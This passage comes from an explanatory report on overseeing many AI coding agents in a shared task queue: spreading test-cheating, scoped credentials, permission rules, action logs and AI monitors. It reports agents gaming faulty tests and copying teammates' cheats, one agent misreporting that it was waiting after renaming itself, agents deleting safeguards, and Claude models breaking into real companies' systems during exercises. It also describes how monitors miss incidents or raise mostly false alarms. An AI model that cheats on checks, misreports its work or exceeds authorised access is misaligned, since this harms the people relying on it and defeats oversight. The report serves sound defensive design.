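The rise from one cheat is still very large for all three models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Zero in 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, so the model might still cheat occasionally in a system that runs thousands of tasks. The result also doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general resist copying cheats. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

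Cheating also carried over to new work within a session. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for every ticket may therefore remove most of this carry-over, although the new agent can still open the shared record.

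### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code.

On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid's networks show that one cheat can spread widely without anyone approving it, but whether it does depends heavily on the task. Two problems are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

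### Rejections, reversals and warnings

Agents sometimes copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. Vaid tested an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. In the experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

Other experiments changed one feature of what the agents saw. The results below are all for gpt-5.6-luna.

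| Change | Agents cheating without it | Agents cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence on how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Add a line that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Add a note that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add an honest agent's note to the record | 96% | 93% |
| Send an honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

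Vaid offers two explanations, and the results give some support to both. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents cheated more when the record showed the cheat as accepted, and why they often cited the approval in their written reasoning. The cheat also gives agents a method, because its code passes a test that every honest attempt fails. That would explain why agents copied a cheat even after it was rejected. Correcting the label removes the permission, but agents can still see the code and copy it.

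Warnings worked best when they came early and went directly to the team. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. With one unlabelled cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents were silent.

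All these tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A manager therefore can't learn from the results how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, or whether other kinds of violation spread the same way.

Vaid's agents also did not choose their tasks. Free choice could reduce cheating if honest agents skipped tickets with faulty tests. But it could also make a cheat more likely to enter the record. Suppose such a ticket returns to the queue after every honest failure, and each new agent has the 7% chance of cheating that Vaid found among agents working alone. The chance that an agent cheats within ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Once one does, the ticket closes, and the record shows the cheat as the only solution that worked. A queue could avoid this by setting a ticket aside as soon as an agent reports a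 faulty test.

### What a shared record should leave out

Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop the copying. The suggestions below are inferences from the experiments, which did not test them.

The record that agents read should probably omit the code of rejected submissions, because many agents were willing to copy code even when it was labeled "rejected". Omitting it also hides honest attempts that failed, so agents may repeat them. Showing only the honest failures may also be unsafe. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. When several honest attempts have failed on the same test, it would be better to have someone examine the test than to show the failures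 to the next agent.

If an audit overturns an acceptance, the shop should remove the code from the agents' record instead of adding a correction beneath it. In one test, 68% of agents still cheated after reading such a correction. The shop must also remove the code from the project, where the next agent could otherwise find it. It should send warnings to agents as messages before they start work, because a note in the record made little difference.

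The sentence about acceptance is harder to remove, because agents need some way to tell when a task is finished. The instructions could say that hidden tests will also check the work and that reporting a faulty test counts as a valid result. Agents might then be less likely to see an honest report as a failure.

The copy of the record that people use for oversight should keep all of this material. The engineer needs the original cheat, its labels and the time of each change to find out how the cheating began. If the harness also logs which agents opened the record while it contained the cheat, she can recheck their work first.

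## Permissions for agents whose next task is unknown

The engineer can recheck the work of agents that opened a record containing a cheat, but the harm they could do in the meantime depends on what they had access to. Under push dispatch, she can give payment access to agent 7 alone and have the dispatcher send it every payment ticket. When agents claim their own tasks, any of them may take a payment ticket next. The simplest way to let them all work is to give every agent a standing permission, meaning access that doesn't depend on its current task, for everything that any ticket could require.

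If agents receive their permissions before they claim a task, every agent needs the access that the most dangerous task in the queue requires. An agent correcting a spelling mistake on the help page could also replace the live shop, and a stranger could trick it into doing so. The alternative is for a service to issue a task credential, which covers only the task the agent has claimed and expires when that task ends.

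### Two hundred workers and one production key

Suppose a company has 200 general-purpose agents that spend 2% of their working time on deployments, which put new code on the live site and require a production key. With standing permissions, all 200 agents hold the key, although on average 196 of them are doing something else. With task credentials, about four agents have production access at a time. If the agents' tasks vary independently, more than eight have access at once only about 2% of the time.

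An attack that reaches a random agent therefore has a 2% chance of hitting one with production access, instead of a 100% chance. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who can choose the ticket, because hostile text in a deployment ticket will always reach an agent that is about to deploy.

Lending the same key to four agents at a time would do little to limit how many agents get access to it. If each deployment takes half an hour, the agents carry out 192 a day. If tickets go to agents at random, about 124 of the 200 would have held the key by the end of the first day, and any of them could have kept a copy. The service has to issue a new, expiring credential for each task.

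When agents choose their own tasks and claiming a deployment ticket grants production access, a misled agent can get that access by claiming one. If agents can also create tasks, it can write the ticket first. The queue could block agents from claiming tickets they wrote, but two misled agents could still claim each other's. A safer rule requires a person to approve any ticket that grants production access, whoever wrote it, before an agent can claim it.

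Broad standing access seems to be common. *Delegation Without Escalation* quotes a vendor's small 2026 audit of 30 popular open-source agent projects, in which 93% used API keys (passwords for software) with no limit on what each key could do. None of the projects gave each agent a cryptographic identity, which a service needs in order to issue credentials to one agent and refuse them to another.

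### Identifying an agent

Many agents use a person's login. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log shows an employee's account opening a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against sharing logins with agents, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

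The most detailed proposal for replacing shared logins is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, and a cryptographic key proves that the identifier belongs to the agent presenting it. Before issuing these credentials, the system can check which software the agent is running and where. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's page in the IETF's records, so the details may change.

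In a group of 200 identical workers, each running copy of the software needs its own identifier because they all use the same model. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with its task. A shared queue can use both, with a fixed identifier that lets an engineer follow agent 12 from ticket to ticket and a separate credential for each task that names the ticket.

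Identifiers are useful to outsiders too. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI suggests that a bank could require a digital signature that uniquely identifies the agent using its services.

Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to the credentials. The harness keeps them and attaches them to the model's requests. A hostile ticket therefore cannot trick the model into revealing a password, but it can still trick the model into making a harmful request, and the harness will attach a valid credential to that request.

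### From claim to credential

Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth, a standard that many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. In OAuth, an authorisation server, or issuer, gives out tokens, and other services check a token before they do what its holder asks. Combined with a shared queue, the process could work like this for the O'Brien ticket:

1. Agent 12 starts up. A provisioning service checks its container and gives the harness a short-lived certificate that identifies agent 12.
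2. The harness asks to claim the ticket and presents the certificate.
3. The queue checks eligibility. The ticket must be open, a person must have approved it, and agent 12 must be one of the agents that may do checkout work.
4. The queue records the claim with a 10-minute lease. The issuer confirms the claim with the queue and grants a token that expires with the lease. The token lets agent 12 change a separate copy of the checkout code and run the payment tests, but not read customer records or alter the live site.
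5. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the code store refuses anything that the token doesn't cover.
6. Whenever the harness renews the lease, the issuer grants a new token. Once the task ends or the lease lapses, the issuer grants no more, and the last token soon expires.

The code store's check is a conventional program, so no argument from the model can change its result. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published in October 2026, call for this separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

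Expiring tokens also stop an agent that freezes and resumes after its lease has expired. The code store rejects its late repair, and a mail server that checks tokens would reject its email to the customer. Ordinary services already check expiry dates, but few compare fencing tokens.

The expiry times do not match automatically. A service may have to swap the agent's token for one that another service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for such swaps by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so extending the first does not extend the second, and cancelling the first may not cancel it. If agent 12's token is swapped for an hour-long one at the payment company, that access can outlast the lease by 50 minutes unless the issuer sets an earlier expiry.

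Whether cancelling a token takes effect before it expires depends on how the service checks tokens. The service can verify the issuer's signature and the expiry date itself, which is quick, but then a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. Or it can check each token with the issuer, which detects cancellations but requires the issuer to always be available.

Some proposals keep usable credentials further from the agent. In a 2026 response to NIST, the company Project Navi proposed three software development containers, one each for an untrusted agent, a broker and a privileged runner, with access granted through "capability leases". IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft, ties each token to specific operations and resources and hides the underlying OAuth token from the agent. These documents specify designs without testing them, so they don't show how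 many attacks such a system would stop.

When a credential expires, the agent keeps what it learned while the credential was valid. Suppose an agent reads customers' addresses for one ticket and then claims another that involves posting on a public forum. It can no longer open the address file, but the addresses are still in its context. Ending the session when the credential expires removes them from its context, but not from any notes the agent left in the shared record.

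### On whose authority an agent acts

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to act for someone else. In impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the other person, so a service cannot tell the agent from that person. In delegation, the token identifies both. If the engineer delegates the O'Brien repair to agent 12, the token lists her as the subject and agent 12 as the actor.

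A token can also record a delegation chain by listing earlier actors, one inside another. If the engineer gave the job to a lead agent, which passed it to agent 12, the token would name the engineer as the subject, agent 12 as the current actor and the lead as the previous one. The standard treats earlier actors as information only. A service must base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, so it cannot refuse a request because a distrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

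Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lets services record earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the list over several exchanges. Their draft offers two levels of evidence. In the simpler one, the token issuer vouches for the chain. In the stronger one, each actor also signs its own step, so an auditor can later check that it took part. A signature doesn't show that the instruction was sensible, and the draft leaves the safety of a request's content out of scope.

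Shared queues make chains harder to maintain because one agent does not hand work directly to another. Agent 9 might file a follow-up ticket on Monday that agent 12 claims on Thursday. By then agent 9's credential has expired, and no agent had been assigned to the work when agent 9 filed the ticket. The queue therefore needs to store the chain with the ticket, including the ticket that led to it and the person who approved it. When agent 12 claims the follow-up, the issuer can copy this history into agent 12's credential.

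If the queue doesn't store the chain, agent 12 appears to act on the queue's authority. Anyone who can add a ticket can then use the access of any agent that might claim it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Biometric Update reports that NIST believes stopping this takes several of the ten principles together, including delegation and limits on access.

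### Shrinking rights

A chain becomes safer if nobody can pass on more access than they have. Let Rₙ be the set of actions that the holder at step n may take, and Tₙ the time at which that permission expires. The rule is then

Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ and Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ

so each step allows the same actions as the one before or fewer, and expires no later. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, also limits the size of an action. An engineer who can refund any order up to £500 might approve a ticket for one refund of up to £50 on one order. Agent 12 could then get a ten-minute credential for that refund, and the payment service could receive permission for the exact amount of £42.

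Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token for the last of these steps. The token fixes details such as the amount, so someone who stole it from a log could not use it for a larger refund or a different transaction.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent can use and the values it can give them. A holder with permission to delegate can make a token with equal or narrower rights without contacting the issuer. The format therefore prevents access from growing along the chain but doesn't ensure that it shrinks, so a careless lead agent could pass all its rights to every worker.

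The rule also affects follow-up tickets. Suppose agent 12 has access only to the checkout code and finds damaged records in the customer database. It can file a ticket, but it can't attach database access that it doesn't have. A person responsible for the database has to approve the ticket and grant that access. This delays some useful repairs, but it also prevents an agent with little access from filing a ticket that gets a more powerful agent to do something dangerous.

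### Permission rules in Claude Code agent teams

Anthropic's agent teams set permissions by teammate rather than by task. Each teammate starts with the lead's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval. If the user has turned off permission checks for the lead, every teammate runs without them too. The user can change a single teammate's mode later but cannot set it individually at launch, so teammates meant for risky work start in the same mode as those meant for harmless work.

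The one exception Anthropic lists is a strict mode that allows only tools the user has approved in advance, which teammates do not inherit. A user who relies on that mode for the lead should check the mode of each new teammate. This is easy to overlook because the software does not ask the user to confirm a launch and, when the feature is on, can form a team without being asked.

The user can limit a teammate by giving it a role with a fixed list of tools. A reviewer could have tools for reading files but none for changing them. The list stays the same from task to task, so it narrows the teammate's standing permissions but doesn't tailor them to each task. A teammate with broad access keeps that access even while correcting a spelling mistake. The conditions for claiming a task cover its owner and prerequisites but not access, so a reviewer could claim a ticket that it has no tools to complete.

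Connections to outside tools are even harder to separate by role. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software and data. MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents, according to Booth and colleagues, so a server could in principle require a different token for each task. But teammates that run inside the main terminal load their MCP servers from the project's and user's settings and ignore any servers listed in their role.

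The rules on relayed approval are stricter. When one agent messages another, the software labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not the user. One agent cannot approve another's permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. If the user refuses to let agent 12 delete a file, agent 12 may not ask agent 15 to delete it instead. In auto mode, a classifier replaces many of the prompts. It treats a claim such as "the user has approved this" as untrusted when it comes from another agent. It also reviews each message before delivery and can block it.

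These rules exist because a message from an agent is poor evidence of what a person wants. Kasselman and colleagues apply a similar principle to confirmations from real users. If a person clicks "yes" in an agent's own window, the agent must not treat the click as sufficient authorisation. The issuer has to turn the confirmation into a grant that other services can verify. Otherwise each service would have to trust the agent's report that somebody clicked.

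Permission prompts and task credentials solve different problems. A prompt lets a person refuse an action that seems wrong for the task. When prompts become too frequent, Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance, but those approvals then become standing permissions for the whole team.

### Separate queues for each level of risk

A company can avoid much of this complexity by sorting tickets into queues by risk and giving each queue its own agents. The shop might put help pages in one queue, code changes in another, and deployments and refunds in a third. Only agents that serve the third queue would have access to the live site.

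For the company with 200 agents, deployments amount to four agents' full-time work. A group of exactly four would fall steadily behind, because deployments arrive irregularly and agents cannot make up the time they spend idle. The table uses Erlang's standard formula for a queue with several workers. It assumes that deployments arrive at random and vary in length, with an average of half an hour.

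| Agents in the deployment group | Share of time busy | Average wait before a deployment starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 50% | Under 1 minute |

With eight agents, there is hardly any wait, and only eight agents have production access instead of 200. Task credentials would reduce that to about four at a time, so separate queues provide most of the benefit without a credential issuer. The engineer also knows in advance which eight agents can deploy, so she can give them stricter instructions and tests, use a model that is harder to mislead, and watch them more closely.

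The eight agents still have access while idle, and an attacker knows which queue to aim at. With both methods, an idle deployment agent would have no access, and an ordinary agent could not get any. This would fit NIST's advice, as Biometric Update reports it, to apply the ten principles according to the risk of an agent's actions, its surroundings, and the data and tools it can use.

Sorting by subject can put a risky ticket in a low-risk queue. For example, a change to the help page could stop customers from paying if the page shares a template with the checkout form. Permissions should therefore depend on which files a change can affect as well as on the ticket's title. An agent that needs more access should return the ticket for a person to re-sort. If the agent could move the ticket to the deployment queue itself, anyone who misled a low-risk agent could reach the high-risk ones.

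Claude Code teams can be separated in a similar way. Each session has a single team with its own task list, so a user could run deployments from a second session and connect only that session to the production system. The separation depends on the settings on the user's computer, since two sessions that load the same settings have much the same access.

### When a ticket needs more than expected

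All these methods assume someone can work out what a task will require. The O'Brien ticket looks like a change to one form, but the cause may be in the shared name check, the database or the payment company's software. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to work out what access a task needs, but leave the method out of their draft's scope.

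One option is a permission template for each type of ticket. All checkout repairs could start with the same access, based on what past repairs used. If the company closes 1,000 tickets a day and templates cover 90% of them, agents will need extra access for the other 100. An issuer could automatically grant some requests, such as reading another file in the same project, and send requests for customer data or the live site to a person. Generous templates reduce the number of requests but bring back some of the unused access that task credentials were meant to remove.

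The issuer should judge a request against the ticket and give little weight to the agent's explanation. For example, an agent working on a ticket about spelling may be misled by hostile text and sincerely report that it needs the customer database. The issuer should not grant access based on that explanation alone.

A person can also approve an agent's plan before work starts. @IT reports that NIST has described an effort to use pre-approved "flight plans", which define the range of actions an agent may take. Such a plan lets the person consider the whole task at once instead of one action at a time. This approach works less well for debugging, where an agent often learns what it must change only after it has started.

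Narrow permissions require more requests partly because of how OAuth combines rights and services. According to Jones and colleagues, a token that names several rights and several services grants every right at every service. If agent 12 needs to write to the code store and read from the payment service, one token for both would also let it write to the payment service, provided that service recognises the same right. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

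Computers can handle the extra requests easily. If 200 agents each renew two tokens every ten minutes, the issuer receives 2,400 requests an hour, or one every 1.5 seconds. Decisions that require a person are the greater burden, because too many can wear reviewers down. Current technology also handles these decisions poorly. Kasselman and colleagues suggest an existing method that sends the user a notification to approve or deny, but they acknowledge that it does not suit confirmations in the middle of a task.

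### The issuer as a point of failure

With task credentials, every agent depends on the one service that issues them. If tokens last ten minutes and the issuer stops working, all 200 agents lose access within ten minutes. Tokens that last a day would survive most outages, but a thief could use a stolen one for up to a day. The shop could use longer tokens for low-risk work and short ones for deployments, so that an outage would delay releases but agents could keep correcting the help page. If agents can narrow tokens and pass them on themselves, as Niyikiza proposes, they also need to contact the issuer less often.

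Theft of the issuer's signing key can do more damage than an outage, because whoever holds the key can create tokens that other services accept as genuine. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case, cited by NIST, in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

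But leaving the production key with every agent is also risky. If each of 200 machines has a 0.1% chance of leaking the key in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A company can probably protect one issuer better than that, but a theft from the issuer would expose every service that trusts it, whereas a leaked production key exposes only the live site.

The NIST guidance therefore covers both protecting each signing key and limiting what it can do. The shop could use one signing key for low-risk tokens and another for deployments, and set the live site to accept only tokens signed with the second. Someone who stole the first key could then forge tokens for the help page but could not change the checkout form.

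## Recording and checking what many agents do

An agent with a narrow credential can still make mistakes. The token that lets agent 12 repair the checkout form also lets it delete the form's name check. The engineer has to monitor the agents to catch this, and since any of them may claim a risky ticket, she needs the same information about all of them: signs that each is running, logs of its actions, queue statistics, and checks on finished work.

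### Signs of life

When an agent's heartbeat stops, its machine has probably crashed or lost its connection, but an agent whose heartbeat continues may still be doing nothing useful or something harmful.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that would have passed any heartbeat check. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done and the account still renamed.

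A progress signal would have caught the waiting. The harness could count how many actions an agent has taken since it last changed a file, got a new test result or received a message, and alert someone when the count passes 20. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of agent teams and judged that a rule against stalling would have applied to 38 of them, although they did not rerun any to check. Such a rule would not have caught the renaming, which looked like progress, and it would not catch an agent that is deleting safeguards, because the deletions also count as changes.

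### Logs of actions

An action log records each tool call with its inputs, result, time, agent and ticket. The harness should write the log, because an agent's own summary may omit or misdescribe what happened. Entries need to be detailed, since a record of a refund is of little use without the order and the amount.

Cursor's team built this kind of log early in its project with many agents. Lin reports that the timestamps let the team replay sessions and follow an agent's work step by step after it had ended. The logs were too long for people to read in full. Ten million tool calls in a week is about 60,000 an hour, and at five seconds each, a person would need 83 hours to read one hour's log. The team therefore also used Cursor's own AI tool to search the logs and compare them with the agents' instructions.

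Lin found that a major fault tended to recur across many agents and tool calls. In one case, many agents interfered with each other by simultaneously running git restore, a command that discards changes to files. A search for repeated events finds faults like this quickly, but is much less likely to find a single agent that removed a safeguard once.

### Measures of the whole queue

The claim history provides another view of the agents, and a program can calculate the measures below without reading any of their work.

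| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Age of open tickets | Work that agents avoid or cannot start | Whether the ticket is hard, badly written or blocked |
| Abandoned claims | Crashes, stalls and tickets that defeat agents | Whether an agent changed anything before it stopped |
| Repeated failures on one ticket | A task that is too large, or a faulty test | Which of the two it is |
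| Who takes which tickets | An agent that seeks out or avoids one kind of work | Why it does so |

The engineer should count abandoned claims by ticket and by agent. If 12 agents have each abandoned the same ticket, the ticket probably needs rewriting. If agent 15 has abandoned 12 different tickets, the problem is more likely its machine or settings.

An engineer can spot unusual patterns in which agents take which tickets by comparing the counts with what chance would produce. Suppose 20 agents share 200 payment tickets a month. If tickets went to agents at random, each would get ten on average, and in fewer than one month in a thousand would any agent get 25 or more. An agent that took 25 may simply work quickly, or may prefer payment tickets because it has just read the payment code. The count is a reason for the engineer to read that agent's log, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

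None of these measures shows whether the work is correct. If every agent cheated on its tests, the queue would show no old tickets, abandoned claims or failures.

### Checks when an agent marks a task complete

A good time to check an agent's work is when it marks a ticket complete, before other agents have built on the result. The queue can hold the ticket in a "checking" state until a program or another agent accepts the result. Tests are the usual check, and Carlini's experience with the compiler showed that much depends on their quality.

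Even a good set of tests misses changes that nobody thought to test for. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took 100 programs and made five changes to the documented behaviour of each, keeping only changes that left every existing test passing. They gave eight AI models the original documentation and the altered code, and asked them to find the five changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for explaining what had changed. The models knew how many changes to look for, which a checker at the shop would not.

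A checking agent can also approve work it should reject. Wang and colleagues found faulty verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs, for several reasons. In one run, the checker noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. In ten of the 95 runs, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task, so a checker that relied on the team's version would have checked the answer against the wrong question. The checker therefore needs the original ticket and the actual test output rather than the agent's report that the tests passed.

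Sun and colleagues tried a review of this sort on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Their software interrupts the agent before it ends its response and makes it inspect the evidence for its conclusions. In one task, checks of an outside service had passed only because they reused a saved response, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. Codex disclosed this only with the review, and the same was true of the main problem in each of the other four tasks. But the researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without it, and they adapted all five tasks from known failures.

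Checks on results also miss harm that agents do while working. Agent 12 could copy customers' addresses to a public page and then deliver a perfect repair, and only the action log would show the copying.

### Reconstructing who was responsible

With a dispatcher, an investigation can begin with the assignment. With a shared queue there is no assignment, so the engineer has to join several records. Suppose she discovers on Friday that the checkout form has lost its name check. Working backwards from the change, she might find the following:

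| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code store | Change 8841 arrived at 14:20 on Thursday with credential C-310 |
| Credential issuer | C-310 belonged to agent 12, for claim 2 on ticket 517 |
| Queue | Agent 12 made claim 2 at 14:02, after agent 3's claim had lapsed |
| Ticket history | Agent 9 wrote ticket 517 as a follow-up to a customer's complaint, and a support manager approved it |
| Harness log | Agent 12 failed the tests twice, then deleted the check |

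Agent 12 made the change, but another agent and some people may also have contributed to the problem. Agent 9 may have described the task badly, the manager approved it, and whoever wrote the eligibility rule allowed agent 12 to claim it. The company must decide in advance which person answers for each of these steps, since the records show only who did what.

The entries should share identifiers, because matching them by time alone can mislead. If the code store's clock were 20 minutes fast, the change would really have arrived at 14:00, before agent 12 claimed the ticket. The engineer might then blame agent 3. Including the claim number in the credential avoids this mistake. If all the agents used one shared password, she could not confidently connect the change to any claim.

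The agent that made the visible mistake may not have caused the failure. Wang and colleagues compared their findings with human labels of the decisive error in 88 runs. In 37, they traced the fault to a step before the labeled one, usually a wrong assumption already in a plan or fact sheet. They also found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the harness, not an agent, then produced the final answer, yet the human labelers had blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of the 25. The log should therefore also record the harness's actions and attribute them to the harness.

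A complete log also lets investigators test an explanation for what an agent did, by restarting it from a recorded point with different information. In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the recorded run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that clearer limits would have helped.

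### AI models as monitors

Since people can't read 60,000 actions an hour, developers use AI models to read logs and flag what deserves attention. Two studies from October 2026 measured how well this works.

Sun and colleagues tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. For example, an agent might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep while tidying up. Each monitor received the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's attention, with supporting evidence. Given the raw logs, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

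Longer logs were harder, and the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. The researchers also wrote a program that groups each user request with the actions and replies that followed it. This raised the range for the eight models to 37–61%.

Every session in that test contained a decision worth flagging. In another test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no attention and asked three models to tell them apart.

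| Monitor | Correctly flagged, raw log | Correctly flagged, grouped log | Wrongly flagged, raw log | Wrongly flagged, grouped log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught the most sessions that mattered because it flagged nearly every session, so its alerts were almost no help in picking them out. GLM-5.3 with grouped logs was best at telling these sessions from the rest, but it missed almost half of them. Each percentage is based on only 50 sessions, so the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

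Suppose the shop introduces a rule that agents may email only the addresses given in a ticket, and wants to know which agents broke it last month. A monitor would have to reread every log, and do so again for the next rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) instead had one model turn each log into a short factual account, or ledger, without knowing any of the rules. A second model then checked each rule against the ledger alone.

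They tested this on 900 recorded runs from three benchmarks, with eight sets of rules. A small model reading ledgers was significantly more accurate than the same model reading full logs on four sets, with no significant difference on the other four. On one benchmark, checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the full logs. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger, so the method saves tokens from the second rule onwards.

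The hardest rules on that benchmark depended on several facts at once, such as who received an email and which addresses the user had mentioned. With false alarms limited to 10% of compliant runs, the small model caught 60% of violations when given ledgers but only 6% when given full logs. A model more than twice its size caught 45% when given full logs.

Ledgers did worse when the evidence lay in long command outputs or in the wording of a message. They also caused false alarms in a benchmark where both customers and agents could use tools, because the ledgers often didn't record which of them had acted. In a shared queue with 200 agents, not recording which agent acted would be a serious fault. Later checks of the ledger will miss any fact it leaves out, so the company still needs the full log.

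For rules about a single action, a conventional program can do better than either model. When the logs included the inputs to each tool call, a script that listed the calls and their details gave the small model its most accurate results on these rules, at the lowest cost. The shop could use such a script to check for forbidden refunds and use the ledgers only for rules that combine facts.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that monitors could find evidence of errors in logs before runs fail. Such evidence appeared in 68 of the 95 failed runs, and agents acted on it in only 7. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked its annotations against those of human readers. The study also covered only failed runs. Successful runs may contain similar contradictions, and a monitor that flagged those would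 raise false alarms.

A monitor should also give little weight to an agent's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic used three of the cybersecurity incidents to test monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation.

### Why most alerts are false

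Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions an hour, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each hour, it would flag about 9 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
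| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,009 | about 98,991 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. Catching all ten harmful actions would barely change this share. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless action in 11,000.

Real harm can be rarer still. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first three break-ins, which involved six of the about 141,000 runs Anthropic had scanned, or about one in 23,500.

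A false-alarm rate of 1% is also far below what Sun and colleagues measured, although their monitors judged whole sessions instead of single actions. If a company closed 1,000 tickets a day and 10 of them involved a decision that someone should check, GLM-5.3 with grouped logs would flag about 164 tickets, 5 of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna with raw logs would flag 880.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it sets off, so more false alarms are acceptable from a monitor that reads logs overnight than from one that intervenes immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the monitor in the example worked like this, it would wrongly end about 1,000 tasks an hour. Live blocking therefore suits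 narrow rules with few false alarms, such as a ban on reaching the internet from a closed environment.

### Grouping, second checks and sampling

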